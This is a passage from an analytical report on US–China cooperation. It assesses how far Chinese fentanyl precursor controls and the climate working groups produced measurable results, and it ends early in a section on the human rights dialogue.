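Drug cooperation has left a fuller public record than the talks on hacking. China publishes its drug laws, US customs officers weigh what they seize, and American death certificates record overdose deaths. These records can be used to look for a measured change in the problem, which is the top level of the scale, but establishing what caused any change is much harder.

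Fentanyl is a potent synthetic opioid that doctors have long used as a painkiller and anaesthetic. Traffickers could mail it in parcels of less than a kilogram, and the drug was often more than 90 percent pure. Dealers then mixed it with heroin or pressed it into pills. China was the source of 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from shipments in 2016 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service.

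Laboratories make fentanyl from other chemicals, called precursors. Many are hard to police because the industry that produces them also supplies makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics.

Governments control a drug by "scheduling" it, or adding it to a legal list of restricted substances. If the list names each drug separately, criminals can evade the law by slightly altering the molecule, as China Daily explained in 2019. Class-wide scheduling closes this gap by banning a whole family of drugs, defined by chemical structure, including variants nobody has made yet. By April 2026 the UN's drug control board knew of 183 fentanyl-related substances with no legitimate use, and laboratories could make thousands. But a class-wide ban on fentanyl does not automatically cover its precursors.

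### The promise in Buenos Aires and the 2019 ban

In December 2018, Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump at a meeting in Buenos Aires that China would control fentanyl as a class. At the same meeting, Trump postponed a planned increase in tariffs on Chinese goods. China announced the ban on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May.

China's class-wide fentanyl ban was prompt and checkable, and the evidence that the United States influenced it is unusually direct. According to the Congressional Research Service, China said it acted partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern". China also moved faster than the United States, which relied on temporary measures until it made its own class-wide ban permanent in July 2025.

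The State Department credited the Chinese ban with "pronounced shifts" in trafficking. It cited customs data showing that seizures of fentanyl shipped directly from China fell from more than 116 kilograms in fiscal year 2017 to less than 200 grams in fiscal year 2019. But the ban was in force for only the last five months of fiscal year 2019, which began in October 2018. Since customs officers seized less than 200 grams in the whole year, most of the drop must have come before the ban took effect.

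Some sellers may have stopped when Xi made his promise. Others may have feared American prosecutors, who had named two Chinese nationals as top-priority trafficking targets in October 2017. China's postal service had also begun to send advance data on parcels, which helped US officers choose which ones to search. The ban probably did more to keep direct shipments low than to bring them down. In March 2025 the State Department reported that it had detected almost no fentanyl coming directly from China since 2019.

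Mexico replaced China as the main source of US-bound fentanyl from about 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Mexico's Role* (2025). China had already controlled two important precursors, NPP and 4-ANPP, so Chinese traffickers sent Mexican producers chemicals that China had not yet controlled, such as 4-AP. Mexican groups also looked for supplies outside China. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Fentanyl Flow to the United States* mentions fentanyl shipments from India allegedly bound for Mexico.

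American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, kept rising and reached 77,695 in the year to June 2023, even though China had kept its promise and direct shipments from China had almost stopped.

Police cooperation between the two countries produced some results. In November 2019 a Chinese court sentenced nine people for trafficking fentanyl to the United States, after an investigation that began with an American tip in 2017. But by January 2021 China had not controlled any further precursors or let the DEA open offices in Guangzhou and Shanghai, and Chinese nationals whom the United States had charged remained at large.

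The 2019 ban seems to have come from a bargain between leaders. A standing channel for exchanging drug intelligence had existed since 2002 without producing a class-wide ban, although fentanyl was a much smaller problem for most of that time. The US had not yet imposed a fentanyl tariff, but the trade war gave Xi a reason to offer Trump something. The effect of the postponed tariff increase is hard to separate from that of Xi's general interest in calmer relations.

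### The halt of 2022 and the deal of 2023

In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China formally suspended anti-drug cooperation with the United States. Beijing also objected to the United States' 2020 decision to put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over alleged abuses in Xinjiang.

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the United States took the institute off the list. The removal cost American companies nothing, but Washington gave up a penalty it had imposed on human rights grounds.

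China acted quickly at first. Its narcotics commission warned companies about the legal risks of selling chemicals for drug production. Officials inspected sites and shut 25 companies that sold fentanyl precursors, and suppliers paused their international orders, according to the Press Herald. Seven months later, the same sellers told reporters they were operating as usual. Sellers of illegal goods have a reason to sound confident about delivery, so their word isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the crackdown's effect wore off.

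The new counternarcotics working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. China says the two sides have exchanged information more than 100 times since then. Liu (2026) notes in written testimony for a House subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, that US public statements give too little detail to confirm how much this achieved.

In September 2024, Chinese controls took effect on three more fentanyl precursors, including 4-AP, which the State Department had reported traffickers were switching to about four years earlier. Washington had not yet imposed any fentanyl tariff, so the restored dialogue and the American concession are the most likely influences. But a 1988 UN convention already obliged China to control these chemicals, so the working group may have sped up a step that China would have had to take eventually.

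The case of Hubei Aoks, a chemical company, shows what the channel could do. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against the company and several of its employees. China's police ministry had told the department that it had made arrests and dissolved the company. Liu cautions against treating the case as proof of systematic enforcement.

The United States also weakened one of its own channels. In 2024 the DEA closed the offices it had eventually managed to open in Shanghai and Guangzhou, but kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong. It gave no public explanation, though its head reportedly spoke internally of "limited and strained resources".

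### The charge of export subsidies

In April 2024 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused China of subsidising the trade by refunding value-added tax to companies that exported fentanyl precursors and other synthetic drugs, including some that were illegal in China. Its investigators also found that a Chinese prison had owned a chemical company called Yafeng for at least eight years. ProPublica, which obtained Chinese corporate records, describes Yafeng as the hub of a group of firms and websites that sold fentanyl products to Americans.

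Many countries refund value-added tax on exports, so a refund for a chemical with ordinary industrial uses is weak evidence of intent. A refund for a drug with no legal use would be much harder to explain. Even then, a tax schedule that allows a refund doesn't show that officials knew who was claiming it. The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs illicit drug shipments to the United States.

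Beijing generally replies that the crisis comes from American demand and that Washington is shifting the blame. In a March 2025 white paper, it said that it strictly controlled medical fentanyl, had removed or blocked more than 140,000 illegal advertisements, and had ordered 14 online platforms to make changes or shut down. These measures address online sales but not the tax refunds. Yates, a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, said in testimony titled *China's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis* (2026) that China had taken no public action on the refunds by June 2026.

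Weak regulation is a simpler explanation for much of the trade. In 2022 a US commission concluded that China's chemical and drug industries had "outpaced the government's efforts to regulate them", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Yates doubts that such a powerful surveillance state could be so helpless. But both explanations can be partly true, because local officials may have little interest in policing profitable companies unless Beijing makes them.

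### Why overdose deaths fell

The table below lists US overdose deaths and fentanyl seizures alongside the state of cooperation with China. Liu compiled the figures from US government data. The seizure weights are converted here from pounds and cover fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year | US overdose deaths, all drugs | Fentanyl seized by US customs | Drug cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
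| 2021 | 106,699 | 5,100 kg | No formal halt |
| 2022 | 107,941 | 6,700 kg | Suspended in August |
| 2023 | 105,007 | 12,300 kg | Restored in November |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 9,900 kg | Working group meets from January |
| 2025 | 68,632 (provisional) | 5,200 kg by August | Continues under US tariffs |

Synthetic opioids account for most of the fall. Deaths involving them dropped from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, and provisionally to 37,393 in 2025.

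In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argued in *Science* that a "supply shock", a sudden shortage of fentanyl that began in 2023, had reduced overdose deaths, and that Chinese action against precursors might have caused the shortage. Vangelov believes that tens of thousands of people are alive because of the disruption, according to the University of Maryland's account of the study, *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026).

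The study's evidence included a fall in the purity of fentanyl powder from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024, which meant users were getting less of the drug in each purchase. Caulkins and Reuter add in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?* that counterfeit pills also contained less fentanyl. Seizures had dropped 37 percent by the end of 2024. On Reddit, complaints about shortages increased in July 2023 and spiked later that year, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026).

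To see whether China was involved, the researchers looked at Canada. Canadian criminals make much of the country's fentanyl from Chinese precursors, and enforcement at the US–Mexico border should not affect that supply. Deaths fell in Canada as well, which points to a cause that the US and Canadian markets share.

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when fentanyl gets stronger and fall when it gets weaker. The researchers compared the DEA's national purity figures with monthly death rates in four US regions.

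| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National powder purity | Rose from 12.8% to 25.8% | Fell from 24.7% to 11.2% |
| Death rate, Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Death rate, Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Death rate, South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| Death rate, West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Purity doubled in the first period, yet death rates fell everywhere except the West. In the second period, purity and deaths fell together, but two declining series will look related even if neither affects the other. The researchers therefore removed the trend from each series and tested whether the remaining monthly changes in purity predicted changes in deaths. They found a statistically significant link only in the second period, and only in the Northeast and Midwest.

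They also compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, which should have no direct effect on them. Before they removed the trends, both correlated more strongly with deaths than the 0.37 that Vangelov's team had reported for purity.

The purity figures may be misleading. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy on the street. This weakens both the case for a supply shock and the rebuttal to it. If the figures don't reflect what people were using, we can't learn much from the fact that deaths didn't follow them in 2022 and 2023. The test periods were also short, at 15 and 12 months, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

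Other evidence that fentanyl has become weaker or scarcer does not depend on the DEA. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports lower fentanyl levels in urine tests from people entering treatment in Chicago. The Canadian evidence is mixed, since opioid deaths in Toronto peaked around the start of 2021, long before average purity fell in 2024.

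Some competing explanations fit the timing better than others. Fighting within the Sinaloa cartel, a major fentanyl producer, began only around September 2024. The second Trump administration moved thousands of agents from drug work to immigration enforcement, which may have reduced seizures in 2025 but can't explain why they fell in 2024. Wider access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, may well have saved lives throughout the period. Dealers also began mixing in sedatives that make people inject less often.

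The number of people at risk was probably shrinking too. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, partly because doctors prescribed fewer opioids. One forecast published before the decline predicted a peak in 2023. Lower demand would also help explain why the street price of fentanyl did not rise during the apparent shortage. But such slow changes are unlikely to account for a 34 percent drop in synthetic-opioid deaths in one year.

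A supply disruption probably contributed to the fall in deaths, and Chinese controls may have contributed to the disruption. The working group can't have started the disruption or the fall in deaths. Complaints of shortages began in July 2023, while China's suspension was still in force, and the group did not meet until January 2024. The November 2023 deal could have deepened the shortage, since Chinese sellers briefly stopped taking orders afterwards, and the later controls could have prolonged it. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the study, said the disruption had lasted longer than he expected, and he was puzzled that traffickers had not found another source of precursors.

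### Tariffs and the Busan deal

Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025, accusing Beijing of failing to stop the trade in precursors, and doubled it to 20 percent in March. China said the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation, but unlike in 2022, it did not suspend the talks. In June it announced controls on two more precursors. With these, it had controlled all seven fentanyl precursors on the international list.

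The tariff may have hurried that decision, but work on both chemicals was already under way when China published its white paper in March. Most of the fall in American deaths also came in 2024, before any fentanyl tariff. While Washington was pressing China to do more, its own freeze on foreign aid temporarily stopped American programmes further along the supply chain, in Mexico, that helped to intercept precursors and dismantle laboratories.

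Trump and Xi reached a broader deal, which also covered farm purchases, in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Trump cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10 percent. According to the White House, China agreed to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and to strictly control exports of others worldwide.

In November, China began requiring export licences for 13 fentanyl precursors sent to the United States, Mexico or Canada. This is the strongest evidence that American pressure worked. The controls followed the summit within weeks, applied specifically to North America, and covered chemicals that China had not scheduled as drug precursors. China had much less reason of its own to adopt these controls than to honour a UN convention.

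It's harder to say whether the tariff or the offer to reduce it mattered more, since neither would have been much use in a bargain without the other. The working group had at least given officials a place to discuss chemicals before the leaders met, but its earlier results were mostly steps China was already obliged to take.

The controls also have a gap, because exporters do not need this licence to send the same 13 chemicals to other countries. Yates says that precursors already reach Mexico through third countries, including India. A Chinese exporter could avoid the rule by shipping through one of them.

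### Cooperation after the tariff ended

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the fentanyl tariffs did not authorise the president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). If the tariff alone had kept China cooperating, we would expect China to have cooperated less after the ruling.

China added three chemicals to the North American licensing list in May, around Trump's visit to Beijing, and two more on 22 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. That brought the total to 18, according to the Associated Press's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026). Chinese authorities also published standards for convicting and sentencing people in fentanyl cases.

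The Trump administration spent the summer replacing the lost tariffs under other laws, however, so Beijing still had reason to keep Washington satisfied. The timing suggests that China saves visible steps on drugs for summits, as it did in 2018, 2023 and 2025. Yates takes this as a sign that China does only enough to avoid stronger measures. That is plausible, but a control can still restrict a chemical even if China adopts it to improve the mood of a summit.

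Police cooperation has continued between summits. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that the FBI and the Chinese police ministry set up their own drug working group in January 2026, and that three joint drug investigations had been made public that year by late September. In one, the Americans gave Chinese police information about two Chinese suspects in May, and Chinese police arrested 21 people in August. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), the suspects had allegedly dealt in chemicals for making synthetic cannabinoids, which ended up in American prisons.

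That case did not involve fentanyl, but the chemicals that police seized in August were not on China's drug lists. In 2025 the State Department complained that China had often failed to act against companies selling such chemicals.

Another case shows how slow this work can be. The DEA provided a tip in 2023, and in August 2026 a court in Wuhan sentenced a man to six years in prison and his son to five and a half. They had organised illegal sales of 123 batches of controlled stimulants, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

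A handful of cases is little evidence of what happens across a chemical industry of China's size. In June 2026 Liu found limited public evidence of sustained enforcement and proposed judging China by refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions, company closures and blocked payments. Such figures would help show whether the 18 controls have stopped any shipments. On the scale used here, the controls are government acts and the fall in deaths is a measured change, but nobody has established how much of that fall resulted from China's actions.

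Xi cited drug cooperation again when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). About a week later the United States proposed new tariffs on China, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The tariffs follow from USTR's ruling on excess manufacturing capacity, so further Chinese action on drugs would not remove the stated reason for them.

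## Joint projects and national targets: the climate working groups, 2013–2024

Climate talks produced joint projects, as the drug talks produced joint investigations, but they depended even more on who was US president. In March 2016, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping called climate change a "pillar" of the relationship, according to Asia Society's *U.S.-China Climate Relations*. Less than ten years later, the United States had dismissed its last climate negotiators, according to a 2025 letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

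US and Chinese officials, researchers and companies worked on joint projects, which were small and fairly easy to trace. Negotiators also discussed the emissions targets each country set for itself. Those targets mattered far more for the climate, but the talks' influence on them is harder to establish.

### The 2013 working group

The Climate Change Working Group dates from 13 April 2013, the day John Kerry announced the cyber working group. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, led it with Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's planning agency. In February 2014 the two governments agreed on plans for five projects, with a lead agency and a deadline for each task, according to NRDC's *U.S. and China Agree on Concrete Action Steps*. The plans were unusually specific, since few promises in the trade dialogues had deadlines.

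The table below draws on the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group's own July 2014 report and on a GAO audit, *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016).

| Project | Main activities | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy vehicles | Workshops, a study tour, plans to test the same engine in both countries | Contributed to new standards |
| Power grids | Workshops to compare two sites in each country | Demonstration sites |
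| Carbon capture | Data sharing between paired American and Chinese companies and universities | Six demonstration projects in China |
| Efficiency in buildings and industry | A white paper on energy-saving contracts, help with a Chinese rural building standard | Three company partnerships |
| Emissions data | American help with Chinese reporting systems for ten industries | Plans for two workshops and a study tour |

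The vehicle project came closest to changing national rules. In 2014 both governments said they intended to finish new fuel-efficiency standards for heavy vehicles by the end of 2016. The United States finished its standards in August 2016. China issued its fuel limits in early 2018, more than a year late, and a stricter exhaust standard for heavy vehicles in June 2018, about six months late. These government actions can be verified, but it is uncertain how much the United States contributed to China's standards. China modelled its exhaust standards mainly on Europe's and had its own reasons to want cleaner air.

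The power projects tested smart grids, which use digital controls to balance electricity supply and demand. The working group deserves credit for comparing the sites but not for creating all of them, since one was in an eco-city in Tianjin that China was building with Singapore.

Carbon capture traps carbon dioxide from a power station or factory before it reaches the air. In July 2014 the group announced four pairings, including one between China's Huaneng and America's Summit Power to exchange information about their coal plants. Summit never built its Texas plant. By 2016 the project included six demonstrations in China, with some technical help from American partners. Some of them used the captured gas to push more oil out of the ground, which offsets part of the climate benefit.

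US agencies had set numerical targets for most of this work, but many were not due until late 2016 or 2017. By September 2015 the group had trained 48 of a planned 900 people and attracted $11,000 of a planned $1.65 million in investment. But agencies projected that policies and technologies linked to the group would avoid 14 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, about 70 times the target. That figure is a forecast, not a measured cut, and the size of the gap suggests that the agencies set the target badly.

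The group had no targets for its work as a whole. State Department officials told GAO that such targets would be difficult to negotiate with China. They also did not share their own performance figures with China, so the two governments had no common way to judge whether the group was succeeding.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

The Clean Energy Research Center was older than the climate working group and had more money. The two countries' presidents established it in November 2009. By September 2015, the US Energy Department had committed $47.5 million to it, while the State Department had committed $5.8 million to the working group's clean energy projects. Each government paid its own researchers, who worked on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings.

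Between 2011 and 2015, the centre recorded 44 significant research results, 26 patent applications and 15 product launches. One team used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found capture could cost much less than researchers had estimated. Another developed and brought to market a sealant that reduces energy use in buildings. Vehicle researchers agreed to share battery test data, which saved months of work.

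It's hard to say whether 44 results was a good return, because the centre set no targets for any of its key measures. Energy Department officials said nobody can know in advance what a research programme will achieve. That is a fair point about individual discoveries, but under US government guidance, agencies are still expected to set targets for research programmes. The count also doesn't show how much energy the new products saved.

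American participants worried most that Chinese partners would copy their technology. An annex to the founding agreement defined how the two sides could share and license inventions. Before work began in each field, all the participants had to agree on a Technology Management Plan that set out their rights in more detail. These plans required them to negotiate in good faith to grant partners in the other country non-exclusive licenses to inventions from joint projects.

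At least one American company told GAO that the plan helped it get the licensing agreement it wanted without a quarrel. Its Chinese partner had wanted an exclusive licence, but the company wanted to be free to license the technology to others in China. CERC-BEE (2021), from the centre's buildings consortium, quotes a participant who praised the "clear and enforceable guidelines".

But companies did not risk much under these rules. American participants shared technology of their own, developed outside the centre, with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Three of the seven companies that discussed the issue with GAO had particular concerns about working in China, such as whether its courts would protect them. Companies may have made no serious complaints partly because they exposed little valuable technology.

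### Refrigerants and the 2014 announcement

In June 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to cooperate on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. In 2016 nearly 200 countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, a treaty change that set a timetable for cutting them. China joined it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. In 2024 the United States finished a rule to reduce HFC leaks and promote reuse, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Sprint to Cut Climate Super Pollutants* (2024). This is probably the best example of a presidential understanding that led to binding commitments by both countries, although many other governments had been pushing for the same treaty.

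The two presidents' joint announcement of November 2014 attracted more attention. The United States set a target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and intended to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

The United States missed its target. Its emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level in 2024, and they rose the following year. China is likely to meet its target for peaking emissions. Independent analysis suggests that its emissions have already peaked, about five years early, according to ABC17 News. The International Energy Agency is more cautious and expects a peak before 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). But China's target was easier, because it allowed emissions to rise for about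 15 years, while the United States had to start cutting immediately.

### Stops and restarts

At the last round of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, in June 2016, both governments repeated their commitment to join the Paris Agreement, according to USC's *The United States and China build on Paris Agreement*. Under that 2015 treaty, each country sets its own emissions target. In June 2017, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement.

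The working group lapsed. Joanna Lewis, who has written a book on international partnerships in Chinese clean energy, noted that the two countries signed no new climate or energy accords in Trump's first years, Pakistan Link reported. The research centre lasted longer. Its second phase was due to run until 2020, according to WRI's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*, and in 2021 its buildings consortium was still advertising the benefits of taking part.

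Under Joe Biden, Kerry became climate envoy and resumed talks with Xie. At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, the two governments announced a new working group on climate action in the 2020s. Blaugher, Malden and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Economics and Trade Bulletin*, prepared for a congressional commission, that China had made no new commitments at the conference. That is a little harsh, because China said in the Glasgow declaration that it would write a national plan on methane, a potent greenhouse gas, and published one two years later.

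The new group was slow to start. China halted climate talks in August 2022, along with the military and drug talks. In November 2023, two years after Glasgow, Kerry and Xie were still only agreeing to "operationalize" the group. Their *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) is named after the California estate where they met. It came out the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, as Li Shuo of the Asia Society notes in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*.

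The group finally met in Washington in May 2024 under new leaders, John Podesta for the United States and Liu Zhenmin for China. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* describes discussions of each country's policies, as well as plans for further technical talks. By the time the group met again in Beijing in September, four sub-groups had begun work, according to an official summary reposted by Public (2024).

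Contact between the two governments on climate largely ended in 2025. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Eliminates Office of the Special Presidential Envoy for Climate* (2025) reports that the department decided in April to eliminate the climate envoy's office, which had led American climate diplomacy. E&E News' *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks* quotes a department spokesperson calling the office that oversaw climate talks "unnecessary".

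Some local cooperation may survive. *Steady States (II)* reports that in September 2024 Shenzhen's Yantian port agreed to work on cleaner energy with the port of Long Beach and air quality officials in California. In a NewsChina interview, *Partners in Action (II)*, Liu said cooperation with California was going well.

### The Sunnylands promises, checked

The table below covers the main promises in the Sunnylands statement. The "2024 summaries" are the official accounts of that year's two working group meetings.

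| Promise | What followed | Level of result |
|---|---|---|
| Start the working group | Two meetings in 2024, then no more | Contact |
| Speed up renewable energy to replace fossil fuels | Rapid growth in China; the US government recommitted to fossil fuels in 2025 | Measured change in China, cause uncertain |
| Restart an energy efficiency forum | No mention in the 2024 summaries | Unclear |
| Advance at least five large carbon-capture projects each by 2030 | No mention in the 2024 summaries; not yet due | Unclear |
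| Carry out national methane plans | China reported progress on its plan; the United States updated its own in 2024 | Government act |
| Work together to phase down HFCs | A US rule on leaks and reuse in 2024 | Government act |
| Hold talks on recycling and resource use | A sub-group, and a forum in Beijing in September 2024 | Contact |
| Help to write a treaty on plastic pollution | Negotiators from around the world failed to agree in 2024 and again in 2025 | Contact |
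| Hold an event for states, provinces and cities by mid-2024 | An event in Berkeley in May 2024 | Contact |
| Work to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030 | A stated intention to keep talking about it | Words only |
| Set 2035 targets for the whole economy and all greenhouse gases | Both did, but the United States then left the Paris Agreement | Government act |
| Seek agreement on a review of global progress at the 2023 UN conference | The conference adopted one | Government act |

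Promises to hold meetings were the easiest to keep. Some of the others were loosely worded. For example, a government could "advance" a carbon-capture project without finishing it. The statement also called for "cooperative" projects, which will be difficult while the two governments are not talking about climate.

China released its methane plan earlier in the same month as the Sunnylands statement, in which it promised to carry out that existing plan. The earlier Glasgow talks are more likely to have influenced the plan, which set no overall figure for cutting methane. The American update listed more than $18 billion in funding for methane action in 2024, according to S&P Global.

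The promise that 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases was more demanding, because China's earlier targets had focused on carbon dioxide. In December 2024 the Biden administration announced an American target of a 61 to 66 percent cut from the 2005 level. A month later Trump ordered the second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Xi kept the promise in September 2025, when he announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 percent from their peak.

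It is doubtful that China kept the rest of the promise, which was that both governments' targets would be consistent with holding global warming well below 2 degrees Celsius. Biden officials had urged China to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2035. Before Xi's announcement, Li Shuo told reporters that Beijing considered such demands unrealistic and unfair. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called China's efforts "clearly disappointing", according to E&E News' *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'*. Liu replied that rich countries should cut their own emissions faster.

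### American reversals

The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined three months later. The second took effect in January 2026. The agreement allows countries to leave, so neither withdrawal breached it, but both broke promises to China. At Sunnylands, the United States said it remained committed to carrying out the agreement, but 14 months later Trump ordered the second withdrawal. *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025) describes this as reneging on past deals with Beijing.

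By the tests used for China's promises, this is a failure of compliance, and the lapses after 2017 and 2024 are failures of continuity. China has one comparable lapse, its halt in 2022, which was much shorter than the first American absence. The United States therefore has the worse record of keeping the climate talks going, even though its negotiators often asked for the more ambitious targets.

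Even if no president can bind the next one and voters knew where Trump stood, that explains the reversals without making American promises any more useful to Beijing. Bruegel's *Convergence, not alignment* (2025) suggests that other countries may also see less reason to go beyond minimal commitments if the United States can walk away twice. Liu thinks that the United States will eventually return, and China's environment minister has said that cooperation should continue without it, according to Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026).

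The latest energy agreement between the United States and China, reached with Russia on 19 November 2026, aims instead to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products. Carbon Brief notes that the declaration gave no details or timetable, and analysts doubt that China will act on it soon.

### Would China have acted anyway?

China had strong domestic reasons to build clean energy and limit coal. It wanted new export industries, and smog had become a serious political problem by 2013. Liu himself says that Chinese companies began investing heavily in new energy after 2009, and especially after 2012, so this investment was under way before the working group first met.

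The joint projects were also tiny by comparison. US agencies committed about $97 million to clean energy cooperation with China between 2008 and 2015. New investment in renewable energy in China came to $102.9 billion in 2015 alone, roughly a thousand times as much. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035. US agencies hoped the working group's projects would avoid 14 million tonnes, less than one percent of that decline.

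The main argument for the talks is that they helped diplomacy. Energy and State Department officials told GAO that trust built through the research centre and the working group helped make the 2014 announcement possible, which in turn helped bring about the Paris Agreement. In June 2016 Vice Premier Wang Yang also credited US–China cooperation with the breakthrough in Paris, according to Xinhua's *China, US ready for climate change cooperation* (2016). These officials were all praising their own governments' work, but the timing supports their claims. In the year before July 2014, the working group held four rounds of talks on a future climate treaty, and the two governments agreed to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. The presidents announced their targets in November 2014.

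The talks may also have improved China's technical ability to make such a pledge. A government can't confidently promise that its emissions will peak unless it can measure them, and American officials were helping China develop reporting systems for industries such as power, steel and cement. It is unclear how much this help mattered, because China needed the same data for its own energy policy and planned carbon market.

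The talks probably had much more influence on when and how China made its climate pledges than on how much coal it burned. That influence could still have been valuable if it made the Paris Agreement possible, since the agreement affects emissions in many other countries.

In *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions* (August 2026), Li similarly argues that economics now drives emissions cuts more than diplomacy does, but that the lack of a working US–China relationship still holds back global progress. He wants experts to prepare for a new channel in case a future US administration takes more interest in climate. Chinese officials would then want to know where the United States plans to get its solar panels and batteries if it keeps out the world's main supplier. China makes about 80 percent of the world's solar equipment, so American negotiators would probably have to discuss tariffs as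 well as emissions.

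## Prisoner cases and participants' accounts: the human rights dialogue

The American and Chinese governments never agreed on what their human rights dialogue was for, whereas their climate negotiators at least agreed that emissions should fall. According to Dui Hua's *Means of Engagement*, Western governments held human rights talks to bring about tangible improvement in China, while China held them to persuade the West that improvement was already under way.

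The Dui Hua Foundation, which asks Chinese officials about political prisoners, has published much of the evidence on the dialogue. Its founder, the American businessman John Kamm, also suggested prisoners' names for the US government to raise. He therefore knows the subject unusually well, but he has a stake in showing that such requests work.

### How it began and how often it met

In December 1990 Richard Schifter, the State Department's senior human rights official, visited Beijing and Shanghai and handed over a list of 150 political prisoners. Until then China had dismissed American questions about human rights as interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rights Talks With China Mark Policy Shift* (1991). Some critics thought Washington had conceded too much to get the visit. Beijing agreed to it when President George H. W. Bush received China's foreign minister, a meeting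 that in effect ended the remaining American limits on high-level contact.

China had two reasons to begin regular talks in 1991. Congress was threatening to revoke its normal tariff treatment, then called most-favoured-nation status, and a United Nations body had censured China in August 1989, after the army fired on protesters in Beijing. Kamm (2023) writes in *Of Dialogues and Prisoner Lists* that China never again lost a UN vote on its human rights record, and that it persuaded Western governments to move their criticism into closed meetings.

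The talks were supposed to be annual, but the two governments had held only 19 rounds by 2015. China ended them in January 1995, resumed them in January 1999, and cancelled them again that year after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade. By Beijing's count, the round in late 2002 was the thirteenth. Kamm said in 2004 that "no one at the State Department is keeping score" (remarks published in Brookings, 2012).

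Both governments then contributed to the longest break in the talks. The Bush administration stopped them after December 2002 because it thought they were ineffective, according to the Center for American Progress' *Conduct a Regular Bilateral Dialogue on Human Rights with China*. VOA's *China Criticizes Proposed UN Resolution on Human Rights* (2004) reported that China announced its own suspension in March 2004 because Washington planned to seek a UN resolution criticizing China. The talks resumed in May 2008, shortly before the Beijing Olympics.

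The last known round took place in Washington in August 2015. Dui Hua's *Joe Biden's Policy on Human Rights in China* (2020) says the United States suspended the dialogue in 2016 because Tom Malinowski, who had led the American side, considered it a "waste of time". Three years later Kamm wrote that China had suspended it after President Obama met the Dalai Lama, and that Malinowski had dismissed it as a waste of time anyway.

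### What happened in the room

One of the fullest accounts is the State Department's *Transcript* (1999) of a briefing by Harold Koh, who led the American side that January. The delegations talked for more than ten hours over two days. The Americans raised the recent jailing of democracy activists, prison labour, Tibet and limits on religion. The Chinese raised American prison conditions, the racial make-up of the prison population and the death penalty. Koh valued the length of the talks because senior officials usually had only a few minutes for human rights in other meetings.

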